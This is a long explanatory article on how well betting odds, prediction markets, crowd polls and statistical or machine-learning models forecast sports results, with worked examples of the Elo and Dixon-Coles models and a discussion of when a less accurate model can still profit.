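- A baseline that gave every home team a 58% chance, the historical average.
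- A win-loss model with three inputs.

The formula for the win-loss model is

P(home win) = 0.58 + (R_home − R_away) / 2

where R is the share of its last 16 games that a team won. If the home team won 12 of its last 16 and the visitors won 8, the home team's chance is 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.50)/2, or 70.5%. The model ignores injuries, the weather and the strength of past opponents.

The table gives each method's typical error (the square root of the average squared error), calibration error and discrimination. Higher values are better only for discrimination.

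| Method | Typical error | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas market | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| TradeSports | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Probability Sports contest | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Win-loss model | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Paid poll | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Home-team baseline | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The paid workers could tell strong teams from weak ones as well as the markets could, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. The two polls cover different seasons, so their scores are not directly comparable.

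Goel and colleagues also compared forecasts of the final point difference. The typical error was 13.3 points for the markets, 13.4 for the contest, 13.7 for the win-loss model and 14.5 for the baseline. The contest's error was only 1% larger than the markets', and the win-loss model's only 3% larger. The markets had no obvious flaw that would explain these small gaps. Adding the identities of the two teams to the point spread did not improve the forecasts.

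One possible explanation is that the NFL works to keep its teams evenly matched, which leaves few differences between teams for forecasters to use. Goel and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the 37% of games that paired a winning team with a losing one. The baseline's error rose to 15.1 points, but the win-loss model stayed within half a point of the markets. In baseball, where teams collect far more statistics, the typical error was 0.49 for both the Las Vegas market and the win-loss model, and 0.50 for the baseline.

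The comparison was clearest for films, where the task was to predict opening-weekend revenue. The market was the Hollywood Stock Exchange, where people trade shares in films with play money. On a logarithmic scale, the error was 1.90 for a forecast that every film would earn the average, 0.69 for a model that used only the numbers of cinema screens and web searches, and 0.65 for the market.

Goel and colleagues conclude that two or three simple facts provide nearly all the predictive power, and that everything else traders know adds little. They argue that a company deciding whether to launch a product would rarely act differently because of forecasts that were a few percent better, but they accept that small gains can add up in betting.

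The 3% figure understates the market's advantage, because most of the 13.3-point error is luck that no forecaster could remove. Improvement over the baseline is a fairer measure. The market cut the error by 1.2 points and the simple win-loss model cut it by 0.8, about two-thirds as much. That still supports diminishing returns, but the remaining third of the market's improvement is not trivial.

### What a 3% gap is worth to a bettor

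Suppose a bookmaker set its point spreads with the win-loss model, and a bettor knew the Las Vegas spread. If the Las Vegas spread already reflects everything in the model, the two spreads would typically differ by

√(13.7² − 13.3²) ≈ 3.3 points

The bettor would back whichever team the Las Vegas spread favoured relative to the bookmaker's. If the differences and the scores follow normal distributions, the bettor's winning rate is

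½ + arctan(3.3 / 13.3) / π ≈ 0.58

That is well above the 52.4% break-even rate for point-spread bets and gives an edge of about 10%. A bookmaker who offered it would soon go out of business. By the same rough calculation, the contest average, which was only 0.1 points worse than the market, would let the bettor win about 54% of the time.

A forecaster can be almost as accurate as the market and still be far from able to bet against it profitably. This may be true of a system reported to have come "within 3%" of the odds.

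### How to get a good forecast from a crowd

An earlier comparison, *Information Markets vs. Opinion Pools* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2005), used forecasts of 210 NFL games from the 2003 season by 1,966 people who had entered the contest behind Probability Sports. An entrant's score for each game was 100 points minus 400 times the square of the probability they had given to the losing team. Giving the winner 80% therefore scored 84 points, and giving the loser 80% scored −156.

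Chen and colleagues compared the pooled forecasts with prices on TradeSports and on NewsFutures, a play-money exchange. They used the last price before noon on game day, the contest's deadline, so neither traders nor entrants had later news. The average squared error was 0.2114 for NewsFutures, 0.2118 for TradeSports and 0.2174 for the plain average of all entrants' forecasts. None of these differences was statistically significant.

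A sample of 210 games is too small to show that the crowd was as good as the markets. The markets also led in Goel and colleagues' study, which covered many more games, so they probably have a small real advantage.

An earlier study of the same contest, by Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues, found that the markets were significantly better than the average of the entrants' forecasts. The results differ because the contest's website counted every missing forecast as 50%, which pulled the average towards 50%. When Chen and colleagues left entrants out of the average for games they had skipped, most of the markets' advantage disappeared.

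Giving more weight to entrants with better records did not improve on the plain average, and neither did using only the best performers. Accuracy levelled off at about 200 people. Adding entrants who were individually worse than a coin toss did no harm, probably because their errors partly cancelled out.

A geometric average, which multiplies the forecasts instead of adding them, produced more extreme probabilities. It had the lowest absolute error of any method but the highest squared error. Absolute error is not a proper score, so a researcher who reported only that measure would have ranked the worst of the pooled forecasts as the best.

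How a question is asked also affects how well people forecast. In *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson, Jeff Galak and Shane Frederick found that people who chose between teams against the point spread made poor choices as a group. People who instead estimated the point difference made "vastly wiser" predictions against the same spreads. Choosing against the spread probably goes worse because people first decide who will win and then fail to adjust for the spread.

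*Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015) reports 19 experiments in which 10,895 participants made 415,960 predictions about 724 professional games. Asking people for detailed predictions about a game made some of their other predictions about it worse.

Simmons later entered a contest at the Wharton business school in which staff and students picked 239 NFL games against the spread. By his account in Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, he took every pick from a statistical model by Cade Massey, a Wharton professor, and Rufus Peabody, a sports analyst, and won. All of his colleagues picked significantly more favourites than underdogs, as bettors in general do.

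That is weak evidence for following a model, because it was one contest in one season and he did not randomly assign people to follow the model or overrule it. Over 239 games, the standard error of a guesser's success rate is about three percentage points, so luck alone could put a guesser well ahead of the field. The evidence for his colleagues' bias is stronger, because every one of them showed it and it matches the betting data in Levitt and in Paul and Weinbach.

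### Kalshi and Polymarket against sportsbooks

Prediction markets were small when Goel and colleagues wrote. Moshrefi (2026) reports in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* that the two largest, Kalshi and Polymarket, passed $150 billion in combined lifetime trading in April 2026. Much of that trading is on sports, so these exchanges now compete directly with American sportsbooks.

Direct comparisons on the same games are still scarce, and the two for American football come from outside the scholarly literature. *Prediction Markets vs. Sportsbooks* (Cotti, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, compared Kalshi with the sportsbook DraftKings on 285 NFL games in the 2025–26 season. Kalshi had a slightly better Brier score, but the gap was only marginally significant and largely disappeared after Cotti adjusted for differences in how spread out the two platforms' probabilities were.

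The other comparison, *NFL 2025 Season · Quantitative Research*, appears on a personal website and covers the same number of games. The average of seven sportsbooks was the most accurate forecast, and Polymarket did no better than sports broadcaster ESPN's model, despite more than $1 billion in trading.

These results need not conflict, since an average of seven firms is harder to beat than DraftKings alone. One season is also too short to show which forecasts are better. If one platform always quoted the true probability and the other was always off by three percentage points, the expected difference in average squared error would be 0.03², or 0.0009. Over 285 games, the standard error of that difference is about 0.0016. The expected difference would reach two standard errors only after roughly 3,800 games, or 13 NFL seasons.

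Cotti also found that both platforms became less accurate as kick-off approached, though with so few games that may be chance. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026), which covers more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts on all subjects, found that prices became more accurate towards the close.

Basketball offers a larger but less direct comparison, because the two sets of games came from different seasons. Kalshi's closing prices in Angelini and De Angelis had the same average squared error as the rescaled bookmakers' odds in *Predictability in Major League Sports*. This shows only that the two kinds of price are in the same range of accuracy.

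During the 2026 World Cup, Kalshi and Polymarket also picked the winner in several more matches than an informal poll of readers of The Athletic, a sports news site (The Sling, *Prediction Markets Outperform The Athletic Subscribers at the World Cup*, 2026). But the readers were volunteers with nothing at stake, and counting correct picks over a single tournament is a crude test.

Exchanges have had a clearer lead over bookmakers in politics. Aktuğ and Torul (2026), in *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, tracked prices for the 2024 American presidential election on nine platforms at five-minute intervals and estimated how much of the lasting price movement began on each. Polymarket and the British exchange Betfair together accounted for nearly 85%, and no sportsbook accounted for more than 11%. Sportsbooks changed their odds in fewer than one in 200 intervals, while Betfair's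 price changed in about one in 18.

This evidence shows who moved first, not who was more accurate. A firm whose main business is sport may copy its election odds from elsewhere. In sport, bookmakers such as Pinnacle take large bets from professionals, so they could easily move first.

Exchanges also beat most poll-based forecasts in that election. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), even the least accurate market forecast of the national race beat the best model built on polls. But someone who used the polling site FiveThirtyEight's forecast of which party would control the House of Representatives to bet against Kalshi would have earned 32 cents per dollar. Kalshi's prices were also poor forecasts for individual House districts, where it offered contracts for only six days and few people traded. All of these forecasts concern one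 election, in which the races moved together, so they provide far fewer independent tests than there were contests.

### Are exchange prices well calibrated?

For sport, mostly yes in the last two days before a contract ends. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to fit the equation

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If a is zero, a slope b of 1 means that prices are calibrated. A slope above 1 means that they are too close to 50%, so that favourites win more often than their price implies.

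On Kalshi, the calibration slope for sport was between 0.90 and 1.10 at every interval up to 48 hours before the close. With an intercept of zero, a contract priced at 70 cents wins between 68% and 72% of the time at those slopes. More than a month before the close, the slope for sport was 1.74, and the same price corresponded to an 81% chance of winning. Political prices were too close to 50% at almost every horizon, with a slope of up to 1.83 a week before the close, when a 70-cent contract won about 83% of the time. Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50%.

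Averaging prediction markets' accuracy across all subjects combines very different records. Kalshi's own study of 2.3 million bets, described in Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy*, reported high accuracy by the Brier score, especially on economic and financial questions. Lower Brier scores are better, but a low average can simply mean that many of the questions were easy. A fair test would compare the market with another forecast on the same contracts.

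The measured return on long shots depends heavily on the averaging method. *Makers or Takers* finds a clear favourite-longshot bias in Kalshi's prices. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* reports that Polymarket purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, while purchases at 90 cents or more gained 0.83 cents. Weighting every contract equally shrinks the loss on long shots to 6.3 cents, and first grouping related contracts by event turns it into a gain of 4.1 cents.

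The pattern of losing long shots and profitable favourites was strong in politics and cryptocurrency but absent in sport. The sports result is closer to that of the low-margin Asian handicap market than to that of ordinary football betting, and it fits the view that competition reduces the bias.

Moshrefi examined 23 million trades on Kalshi's basketball, baseball and ice hockey games between March and May 2026. Prices matched results closely from about four hours to half an hour before the end of a game, which includes much of the live play. They did not match closely in the last ten minutes, when ice hockey teams priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never won.

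Moshrefi suggests that traders with losing positions overpay to get out of them. Part of the effect may instead come from sorting trades by the time left until the game's actual end, which nobody knows in advance. If a trailing hockey team equalises late, the game goes to overtime, and the trades made just before the equaliser no longer fall in the final ten minutes. The trailing teams left in the final-ten-minute group are mostly those that lost.

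A market can price single games well and still misprice combinations of them. A parlay pays out only if all of its chosen results happen, so for unrelated games its fair price is the product of the separate prices. Moshrefi found that even when the separate prices were well calibrated, Kalshi's parlays cost more than this product, and the excess grew with the number of games.

Prediction-market prices on single games seem to leave little to correct. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) tested Polymarket's prices on professional basketball 24 hours, 6 hours and 1 hour before the start, with 1,627 markets for fitting and 1,136 from the 2026 season for testing. Adjusting the prices to match past win frequencies barely improved them. The researchers also trained a model to correct the six-hour price, using recent price movements, trading volume and the activity of individual accounts. They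 froze the model before the 2026 season and found no lasting profit in any of those signals.

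## Do statistical and machine-learning models predict better than closing odds?

Statistical and machine-learning models usually don't predict better than closing odds. Models built from past results tend to forecast slightly worse than the odds, and in the most direct test so far, blending a model with the odds predicted no better than the odds alone. A few published models have scored better than bookmakers, but each of those results has a weakness that makes it hard to trust.

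### Elo ratings

One of the simplest models gives each team a single number. The physicist Arpad Elo devised it to rank chess players. If R_A and R_B are the two teams' ratings, the expected result for team A is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A team rated 100 points above its opponent has an expected result of 0.64, which is its chance of winning if there are no draws. After the game its rating changes:

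new R_A = R_A + K × (result − P)

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a defeat. If K is 20, the favourite in this example gains 7.2 points if it wins and loses 12.8 if it is beaten, and the opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Bunker, Yeung and Fujii (2024), in *Machine Learning for Soccer Match Result Prediction*, explain that a large K makes ratings change sharply after every match, while a small K makes them slow to reflect a team's improvement. Some versions add points for playing at home, or make K larger after a big win.

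Elo ratings are closely related to the Bradley-Terry model, in which team i beats team j with probability sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ), where sᵢ is team i's strength. An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of a team's strength. Elo updates ratings one game at a time, while the Bradley-Terry model usually estimates all the strengths at once.

Football forecasters have to turn the difference between two teams' ratings into three probabilities. They often use an ordered logit, which treats away win, draw and home win as successive bands on one scale and estimates the boundaries between them from past matches.

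### The Dixon-Coles goal model

The statisticians Mark Dixon and Stuart Coles published the best-known goal model in 1997. It forecasts the score and derives the result from it. Each club has an attack rating α and a defence rating δ, and the whole league shares a home advantage γ. The expected goals of the home side (λ) and the away side (μ) are given by

ln λ = γ + α_home − δ_away

ln μ = α_away − δ_home

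If γ is 0.25, the home side's attack is 0.20 and the visitors' defence is 0.05, the home side's expected goals are e^0.40, or about 1.5. If the visitors' attack is 0.10 and the home side's defence is 0, the visitors' expected goals are e^0.10, or about 1.1.

The next assumption is that each side's goals follow a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. The probability that the home side scores x goals is λˣe^(−λ)/x!, and the same formula with μ applies to the visitors. Multiplying the two sides' probabilities gives the probability of any score. With expected goals of λ = 1.5 and μ = 1.1, a 1–0 home win has a probability of 11.1%.

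This assumption fits real low scores poorly because the two sides' goals are not quite independent. Dixon and Coles therefore multiply the probabilities of four low scores by a correction that depends on one extra parameter, ρ. The table uses ρ = −0.1.

| Score | Correction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 1 − λμρ | 7.4% | 8.7% |
| 1–0 | 1 + μρ | 11.1% | 9.9% |
| 0–1 | 1 + λρ | 8.2% | 6.9% |
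| 1–1 | 1 − ρ | 12.3% | 13.5% |

The four changes cancel out, so the probabilities still add up to 1. Adding up the probabilities of the scores for each result gives 45.2% for a home win, 28.2% for a draw and 26.6% for an away win. Without the correction, the probability of a draw would have been 25.8%.

A computer finds the ratings, γ and ρ that make the actual past scores most probable. A match played t days ago has a weight of e^(−ξt), so older matches count for less. When Pitcan fitted the model to Serie A, the top Italian division, the best value of ξ was 0.002, which halves a match's weight every 347 days. Weighting like this is necessary because football changes. Home sides won 47.5% of Serie A matches between 2007 and 2013 but only 40.2% between 2023 and 2026.

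### What machine learning adds

Elo and Dixon-Coles fix the form of the relationship between ratings and results in advance. Machine-learning methods learn more of it from the data.

Gradient boosting builds a forecast from many small decision trees. A tree sorts matches into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the home side's rating is more than 100 points higher, and gives each group an estimate. Each new tree is trained to predict the errors left by the earlier trees, and the forecast is the sum of all the trees' estimates. XGBoost and CatBoost are popular gradient-boosting programs.

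A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a non-linear step after each, and training adjusts the weights until the error stops falling. Networks for football forecasting can be tiny. Berrar, Lopes and Dubitzky (2024), in *A data- and knowledge-driven framework for developing machine learning models*, used one with six inputs, three hidden units and three outputs. They also used a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the past matches most similar to the coming one and counts how they ended. For the English Premier League, this method worked best with 154 similar matches.

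Machine-learning methods can combine many inputs and find interactions that nobody specified. But a method that receives only past scores has no more information than the Dixon-Coles model. Bunker and colleagues report that boosted trees do best on such data when their inputs are football ratings. One example is the pi-rating, which keeps separate home and away strengths for each club and limits the effect of very large wins. Berrar and colleagues found that simple algorithms did remarkably well against complex ones, and attribute the successes to knowledge of football.

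They also expected a team's last 5 to 15 matches to matter most. Averaged over 44 leagues, the best number of past matches to use was 40, more than a full season, and in the top German division it was 64. This agrees with the slow decay in Pitcan's model and suggests that recent form matters less than football fans think.

### Pitcan's test on Serie A

Pitcan's study, published in August 2026, covers the 7,220 Serie A matches played from 2007–08 to 2025–26. It compares the Dixon-Coles model to closing odds from the low-margin bookmaker Pinnacle, with the margin removed by Shin's method. Pitcan refitted the model every two weeks, using only earlier matches, and forecast the matches of the next two weeks. Pitcan chose all the settings on the seasons from 2013–14 to 2018–19, then scored the model once on the 2,660 matches of the next seven seasons.

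| Forecast | Ranked probability score | Log loss | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing odds | 0.1905 | 0.9620 | 54.8% |
| Dixon-Coles model | 0.1972 | 0.9858 | 53.4% |
| Shots-on-target model | 0.2001 | 0.9959 | 52.9% |
| Past frequency of each result | 0.2318 | 1.0846 | 40.6% |

The odds beat the goals model by 0.0067 (95% confidence interval 0.0046 to 0.0088), and they led in all seven seasons, by between 0.0044 and 0.0101.

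Goals are rare, so a few lucky finishes can distort a club's ratings. To test whether this made the goals model's forecasts worse, Pitcan fitted the same kind of model to shots on target and converted the expected shots into goals at a league-wide rate of about 0.31 goals per shot. On its own, the shots model did slightly worse than the goals model.

The goals model was better calibrated than the odds on home wins. Pitcan fitted the same kind of equation that Le used for Kalshi's prices, in which a slope of 1 means that the probabilities are neither too cautious nor too extreme. The slope was 0.995 for the model and 1.103 for the odds, so the odds were slightly too cautious. According to the fitted equation, home sides that the odds gave a 30% chance won about 26% of the time, and those that the model gave a 30% chance won about 29% of the time.

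This advantage is modest. By a rough calculation, the market's slope is only about two standard errors above 1, and the odds had the smaller average calibration error on draws and away wins. The odds predicted better overall because they had stronger discrimination.

A calibrated model is still useful for questions on which bookmakers offer no odds. On 1 March 2026 Fiorentina were 16th, just above the relegation places, with twelve matches left. Pitcan used the model to simulate the rest of the season 20,000 times and calculated how much more likely the club was to stay up if it won each match than if it lost. The difference was 7.3 percentage points for the away match against Lecce, another struggling club, and 3.3 for the home match against Inter, the eventual champions. A coach who needs to rest a tired player should therefore rest him against Inter.

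### The pooling weight

To find out whether the model added anything to the odds despite its worse score, Pitcan blended the two forecasts. For each of the three results,

blend = market^(1 − w) × model^w, divided by the total over the three results

The pooling weight w is the value that minimises log loss. Suppose the market gives 0.483, 0.276 and 0.241 to a home win, a draw and an away win, while a model gives 0.60, 0.23 and 0.17. Giving the model a weight of 0.25 raises the chance of a home win from 0.483 to 0.513.

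The best weight for the goals model was zero. Zero is at the edge of the allowed range, so it could have resulted from a fault in the search. To check, Pitcan calculated the error for every weight from 0 to 1. In both the fitting seasons and the test seasons, the error was lowest at zero and rose steadily as the model's weight increased.

The shots model got a weight of 0.35 when blended with the goals model, so it contained information that the goals model lacked. When blended with the odds, it too got a weight of zero, so the closing price apparently already reflected both kinds of information.

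This test can miss a small amount of useful information in the model, because the two weights must add up to one and any weight on the model reduces the market's. The odds were already a little too cautious and the model was more cautious still, so giving the model more weight made the blend even more cautious. When Pitcan allowed negative weights, the best weight on the model in the earlier seasons was −0.225, which makes the forecasts bolder than the market's, but this did not reliably improve forecasts for later matches.

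A regression that gives the odds and the model separate coefficients avoids this problem. Whelan ran such a regression on European football and found that Elo ratings added almost no predictive power beyond the odds. Together, the two results make it unlikely that ratings built from past scores contain much information that the closing odds lack. Neither test covers a model with private information, such as a club's training data.

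### Other leagues and sports

Forrest, Goddard and Simmons (2005), in *Odds-setters as forecasters*, compared published odds with a detailed statistical model on nearly 10,000 English football matches over five seasons. The odds became more effective forecasts over that period, which the researchers link to growing competition among bookmakers. According to a summary by the academic Graham Kendall, the model forecast better in the early seasons, but the odds forecast better by the end. Adding the odds to the model improved it, so bookmakers evidently had information that the model's many variables left out.

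Public competitions are a better test of machine learning, because entrants must submit their forecasts before the matches. In *The Open International Soccer Database for Machine Learning*, Dubitzky, Lopes and colleagues describe the 2017 Soccer Prediction Challenge. They released the scores of 216,743 league matches and asked researchers to forecast 206 matches over the following days. The best forecast submitted in time, from boosted trees with pi-ratings, had a ranked probability score of 0.2063, compared with 0.2020 for bookmakers' odds (lower is better).

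A second challenge in 2023 gave entrants data on 302,691 past matches and scored forecasts of 714 new ones. The average odds of about 13 bookmakers came first among 28 ranked forecasts, with a score of 0.2063. Berrar and colleagues, who organised the challenge, submitted a nearest-neighbour model that came sixth with 0.2117. Entrants had to submit by 13 April for matches played as late as 30 April, while bookmakers could keep changing their odds, so part of the gap may reflect news that came out after the entrants' deadline.

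*Predictability in Major League Sports* tested a Bradley-Terry model on four American leagues, fitting it only to earlier games of the same season. The odds beat it in all four. To make models easier to compare across sports, the table gives each model's improvement over a simple base-rate forecast as a share of the market's improvement. The American scores are rounded to three decimals, so the shares for baseball and ice hockey are very approximate.

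| Competition | Measure | Base rate | Model | Odds | Model's share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serie A | Ranked probability score | 0.2318 | 0.1972 | 0.1905 | 84% |
| 2023 Soccer Prediction Challenge | Ranked probability score | 0.2238 | 0.2117 | 0.2063 | 69% |
| Basketball (NBA) | Brier score | 0.245 | 0.218 | 0.199 | 59% |
| Baseball (MLB) | Brier score | 0.249 | 0.245 | 0.239 | 40% |
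| Ice hockey (NHL) | Brier score | 0.248 | 0.245 | 0.236 | 25% |
| American football (NFL) | Brier score | 0.249 | 0.245 | 0.203 | 9% |

The very low share for American football probably comes from the short season. After eight games, a Bradley-Terry model rates an unbeaten team as almost certain to win its next game. In "Prediction Without Markets", even the simple win-loss model achieved about two-thirds of the market's improvement in forecasting NFL point differences.

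More elaborate NFL models have also been less accurate than the odds. *Is the Football Power Index a Good Bet?*, a conference paper, examines three public models between 2014 and 2022. One is the Football Power Index from the broadcaster ESPN, which rates offence, defence and special teams separately. The other two are Elo models from FiveThirtyEight, one of which adjusts for the quarterback. All three picked the winner more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for always picking the home team. But none matched the odds over its whole record, and all three tended to overrate favourites.

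In tennis, Elo ratings trail the odds by a similar margin. *Dynamic Graph-Based Forecasts of Bookmakers' Odds in Professional Tennis* (Penn, Michael and Bhatt, 2025) collects results from several studies, including a 2016 comparison by Stephanie Kovalchik that covered 2,395 matches from 2014. Her Elo model picked the winner in about 70% of them, and bookmakers did so in about 72%. Models that calculate the match result from each player's chance of winning a point were right in about 67%.

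### Published wins over the odds

The most striking peer-reviewed claims of beating the odds come from the 2017 football challenge. After the competition, Razali and colleagues applied CatBoost and a neural network called TabNet to pi-ratings. Bunker and colleagues report ranked probability scores, where lower is better, of 0.1925 for CatBoost and 0.1956 for TabNet on the same 206 matches, both well below the odds at 0.2020.

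The first reason to doubt CatBoost's lead of 0.0095 is the sample of 206 matches. If the gap between model and odds varied from match to match as much as it did in Serie A, the standard error of the lead would be about 0.004. The lead is more than twice that, which would be fairly good evidence if the model had been chosen in advance. But the results were already public, and Razali and colleagues had compared several algorithms and rating systems.

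The improvement is also suspiciously large. The best forecast submitted in time also used pi-ratings and a boosted-tree program, XGBoost. Replacing XGBoost with CatBoost supposedly improved the score by 0.0138, about twice the gap between Pitcan's model and the market. Mistakes can produce gains of that size. When reviewers checking Pitcan's program deliberately changed one line so that the model used results it should not have had, its score improved by 0.0123, enough to beat the closing odds. This doesn't prove that Razali and colleagues made such an error, but their result needs confirmation on new matches.

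*Evaluating Soccer Match Prediction Models* (Yeung et al., 2024) describes a model that did well on past matches compared with published models from the 2017 challenge. But in the 2023 challenge, where it had to predict matches that had not yet been played, it came 16th with a score of 0.2195.

The 2023 challenge also had a contest to predict exact scores, in which the forecast based on odds came 14th out of 26, behind a rule that predicted the same score for every match in a league. It did badly because the organisers took the single most likely score from the odds but judged forecasts by squared error, which is lowest on average for a forecast of the expected number of goals. In the Dixon-Coles example, 1–1 is the most likely score, but the expected goals of 1.5 and 1.1 round to 2–1. The ranking is therefore poor evidence of how much bookmakers know.

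FiveThirtyEight's basic Elo model picked more NFL winners than the odds did in its first two seasons, but not in any season after that. Two seasons are only about 500 games, so the early lead could be luck. In baseball, *Predictability in Major League Sports* cites a study of the 1986 National League season in which a model based on scores was right 56% of the time and the odds 55%, a difference that could be due to luck or rounding.

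Studies of international tournaments have different limitations. *Prediction of the FIFA World Cup 2018* (2018) tests models against bookmakers' odds by leaving out one World Cup at a time, from 2002 to 2014, and fitting the models to the others. Its forecasts for 2002 therefore use data from 2006, 2010 and 2014, which bookmakers did not have at the time. *Hybrid Machine Learning Forecasts for the UEFA EURO 2020* (2021) and *Modeling and Prediction of the UEFA EURO 2024* (2024) use similar designs for European Championships. All three also remove the bookmakers' margin by proportional rescaling, the weakest method in Goto and colleagues' comparison. Bookmakers, however, can take account of injuries during a tournament, an advantage noted in the EURO 2020 paper. With so few matches, any of these details could change the result of a close comparison.

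### Feeding the odds to the model

Many forecasting models include the odds among their inputs, and Bunker and colleagues note that some studies use nothing else. The practice goes back to the beginning of the field. *The Application of Machine Learning Techniques for Predicting Match Results* (Bunker and Susnjak, 2022) traces it to a 1996 paper in which a neural network predicted NFL games better once it had the betting odds. *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning in Sports Betting* (Galekwa, Tshimula and colleagues, 2024) lists real-time odds among the standard data sources for building a betting model. ESPN's index also uses betting odds to set its ratings before each season.

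Using the bookmaker's odds as an input is fine if the aim is a good forecast. But it is a mistake to praise such a model for coming close to the bookmaker, because it could match the bookmaker exactly by copying the odds. If it does worse, it has lost information that the odds contained.

Pitcan made this mistake in a 2018 study of Serie A and corrected it in a later paper. The models in the 2018 study were given odds from the bookmaker Bet365 and predicted 53.0% of results correctly, which the study compared favourably with 55.3% for betting markets. It also concluded that the odds made little difference to the predictions. The later paper interprets the same numbers as a sign that the models made poor use of the odds.

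A small win over the odds is also weak evidence of forecasting skill when the odds are an input, because the model may only have learned to correct the favourite-longshot bias, as a better margin-removal formula would. Penn and colleagues list seven tennis models, and only a gradient-boosting model that used the bookmakers' odds beat the bookmakers. Its accuracy was 0.10 percentage points higher over 3,996 matches, a difference of about four matches.

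A model that uses the odds as an input should be compared with a version that uses only the odds. If the full model does better on new matches, its other inputs contain information that the market missed. The pooling weight is the simplest test of this kind.

Penn and colleagues train a model on bookmakers' past odds to estimate the odds for matches that bookmakers have not priced yet, such as a possible final. It picked 73.5% of winners over 1,684 Grand Slam matches, compared with 74.1% for the actual odds. At Wimbledon in 2025, it gave Jordan Thompson a 65% chance against Benjamin Bonzi. The bookmakers gave him only 38%, probably because he had withdrawn injured from another tournament less than two weeks earlier. Thompson won, but the bookmakers still had better information than the model, which used only past odds.

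### Why accuracy percentages mislead

Most research in this field reports accuracy, the share of results that a model predicts correctly. Bunker and Susnjak reviewed 31 studies of team sports published between 1996 and 2019, and only three reported the ranked probability score. Accuracy, which they regard as a suitable measure, is a poor one for comparing models with betting odds.

The percentage of correct picks means little without a baseline. Always picking the home side would have got 44.1% of football matches right over Pitcan's 19 seasons, so a model that gets 53% right is less impressive than it looks next to the 33% expected from random guessing. Accuracy depends even more on the sport. Odds pick 69.4% of winners in basketball but only 58.6% in baseball. The much weaker Bradley-Terry model picks 65.2% in basketball, a higher percentage than the best available forecast gets in baseball.

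Accuracy also misses most of the difference between good and bad forecasts. The Bradley-Terry model picked 63.2% of NFL winners, more than nine percentage points better than the home-team baseline, but its probabilities were poor, and its Brier score was barely better than the baseline's. In soccer, a draw is rarely the most likely result, so accuracy barely reflects the quality of a model's draw probabilities.

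Small samples also make it hard to tell skill from luck. The 1996 neural network got 11 of 14 games right in one week (78.6%), but a forecaster who is right 60% of the time would do at least that well in about one week in eight. In Pitcan's 2018 study, the models' accuracy ranged from 47.2% to 53.0% on 218 matches. The standard error was 3.4 percentage points, too large to tell which model was best.

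A model can match some accuracy figures without any forecasting skill. The 2018 study also reported how often each model was right about whether the home side would win, and one model scored 57.8%. The home side won 92 of the 218 matches, so a model that never predicted a home win would have been right 126 times, which is also 57.8%.

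## Can a model that predicts worse than the market still make money?

A model can predict worse than the market overall and still make money if it is right about some of the matches that the market gets wrong. Whether the bettor keeps the profit then depends on how much they stake. The arithmetic is easy to demonstrate with invented matches, but there is much less evidence from real betting odds.

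### When a real edge is too small

Suppose a team's true chance of winning is 0.50 and the market puts it at 0.48. Without a bookmaker's margin, the odds would be 1/0.48, or 2.083, and a bettor would earn 0.50 × 2.083 − 1 = 4.2% on average. A bookmaker with a 5% margin raises the implied probability to 0.48 × 1.05 = 0.504 and offers odds of 1.984, so the same bet loses 0.8% on average.

With a proportional margin of 5%, a bet pays only if the true chance is more than 1.05 times the market's probability.

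### How a worse forecast can win

Suppose that in half the matches the two sides are even, so the home side's true chance is 0.50, and in the other half the home side is underrated, with a true chance of 0.60. The market gives the home side 0.50 in every match, so with a 4% margin the odds on the home side are always 1/0.52, or 1.923. A model gives the home side 0.62 in the even matches and 0.60 in the underrated ones.

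| | True chance | Market | Model | Return on the home side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even matches | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | −3.8% |
| Underrated matches | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +15.4% |

The model's forecasts are worse than the market's, with an average squared distance from the true chance of 0.0072, against 0.0050 for the market. But the model favours the home side in every match, and a bettor who stakes the same amount on each home side earns 5.8% on average.

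When the price is right, a bet loses only the margin on average, however wrong the model is. In the even matches, that loss would still be 3.8% if the model gave the home side a 0.95 chance of winning. When the price is wrong and the bettor is on the right side, he gains the whole error minus the margin. In this example, he needs only one match in five to be underrated to break even.

The model earns money because it contains information that the market price lacks. If a forecaster blends the model's probabilities with the market's to minimise squared error, the model gets 41% of the weight, even though it is less accurate than the market on its own.

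Accuracy also doesn't show which matches a forecaster gets right. In *Wages of wins*, Zimmermann (2017) used several models to bet on three American competitions and found that high accuracy did not always bring high pay-outs. Pay-outs depended on the kinds of match-up each model predicted correctly.

*A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (Clegg, Song and Cartlidge, 2026) reports a possible real example. Its model updates its forecast every minute during English Premier League matches. The model forecast worse than the prices on the betting exchange Betfair, with a ranked probability score of 0.1325 against 0.1281 (lower is better), but simulated bets against those prices returned 1.0%. The 95% interval runs from −3.8% to 5.9%. It is wide despite the 37,467 bets because they all came from 280 matches, and bets on the same match tend to win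 or lose together. A bettor might also have been unable to get some of the recorded prices. The result is consistent with either a small profit or the usual loss.

### The bets with the biggest apparent edge

In the invented matches, a cautious bettor who backed only home sides with an apparent edge of at least 16% would make only the losing bets, because the model's apparent edge is 19% in the even matches and 15% in the underrated ones.

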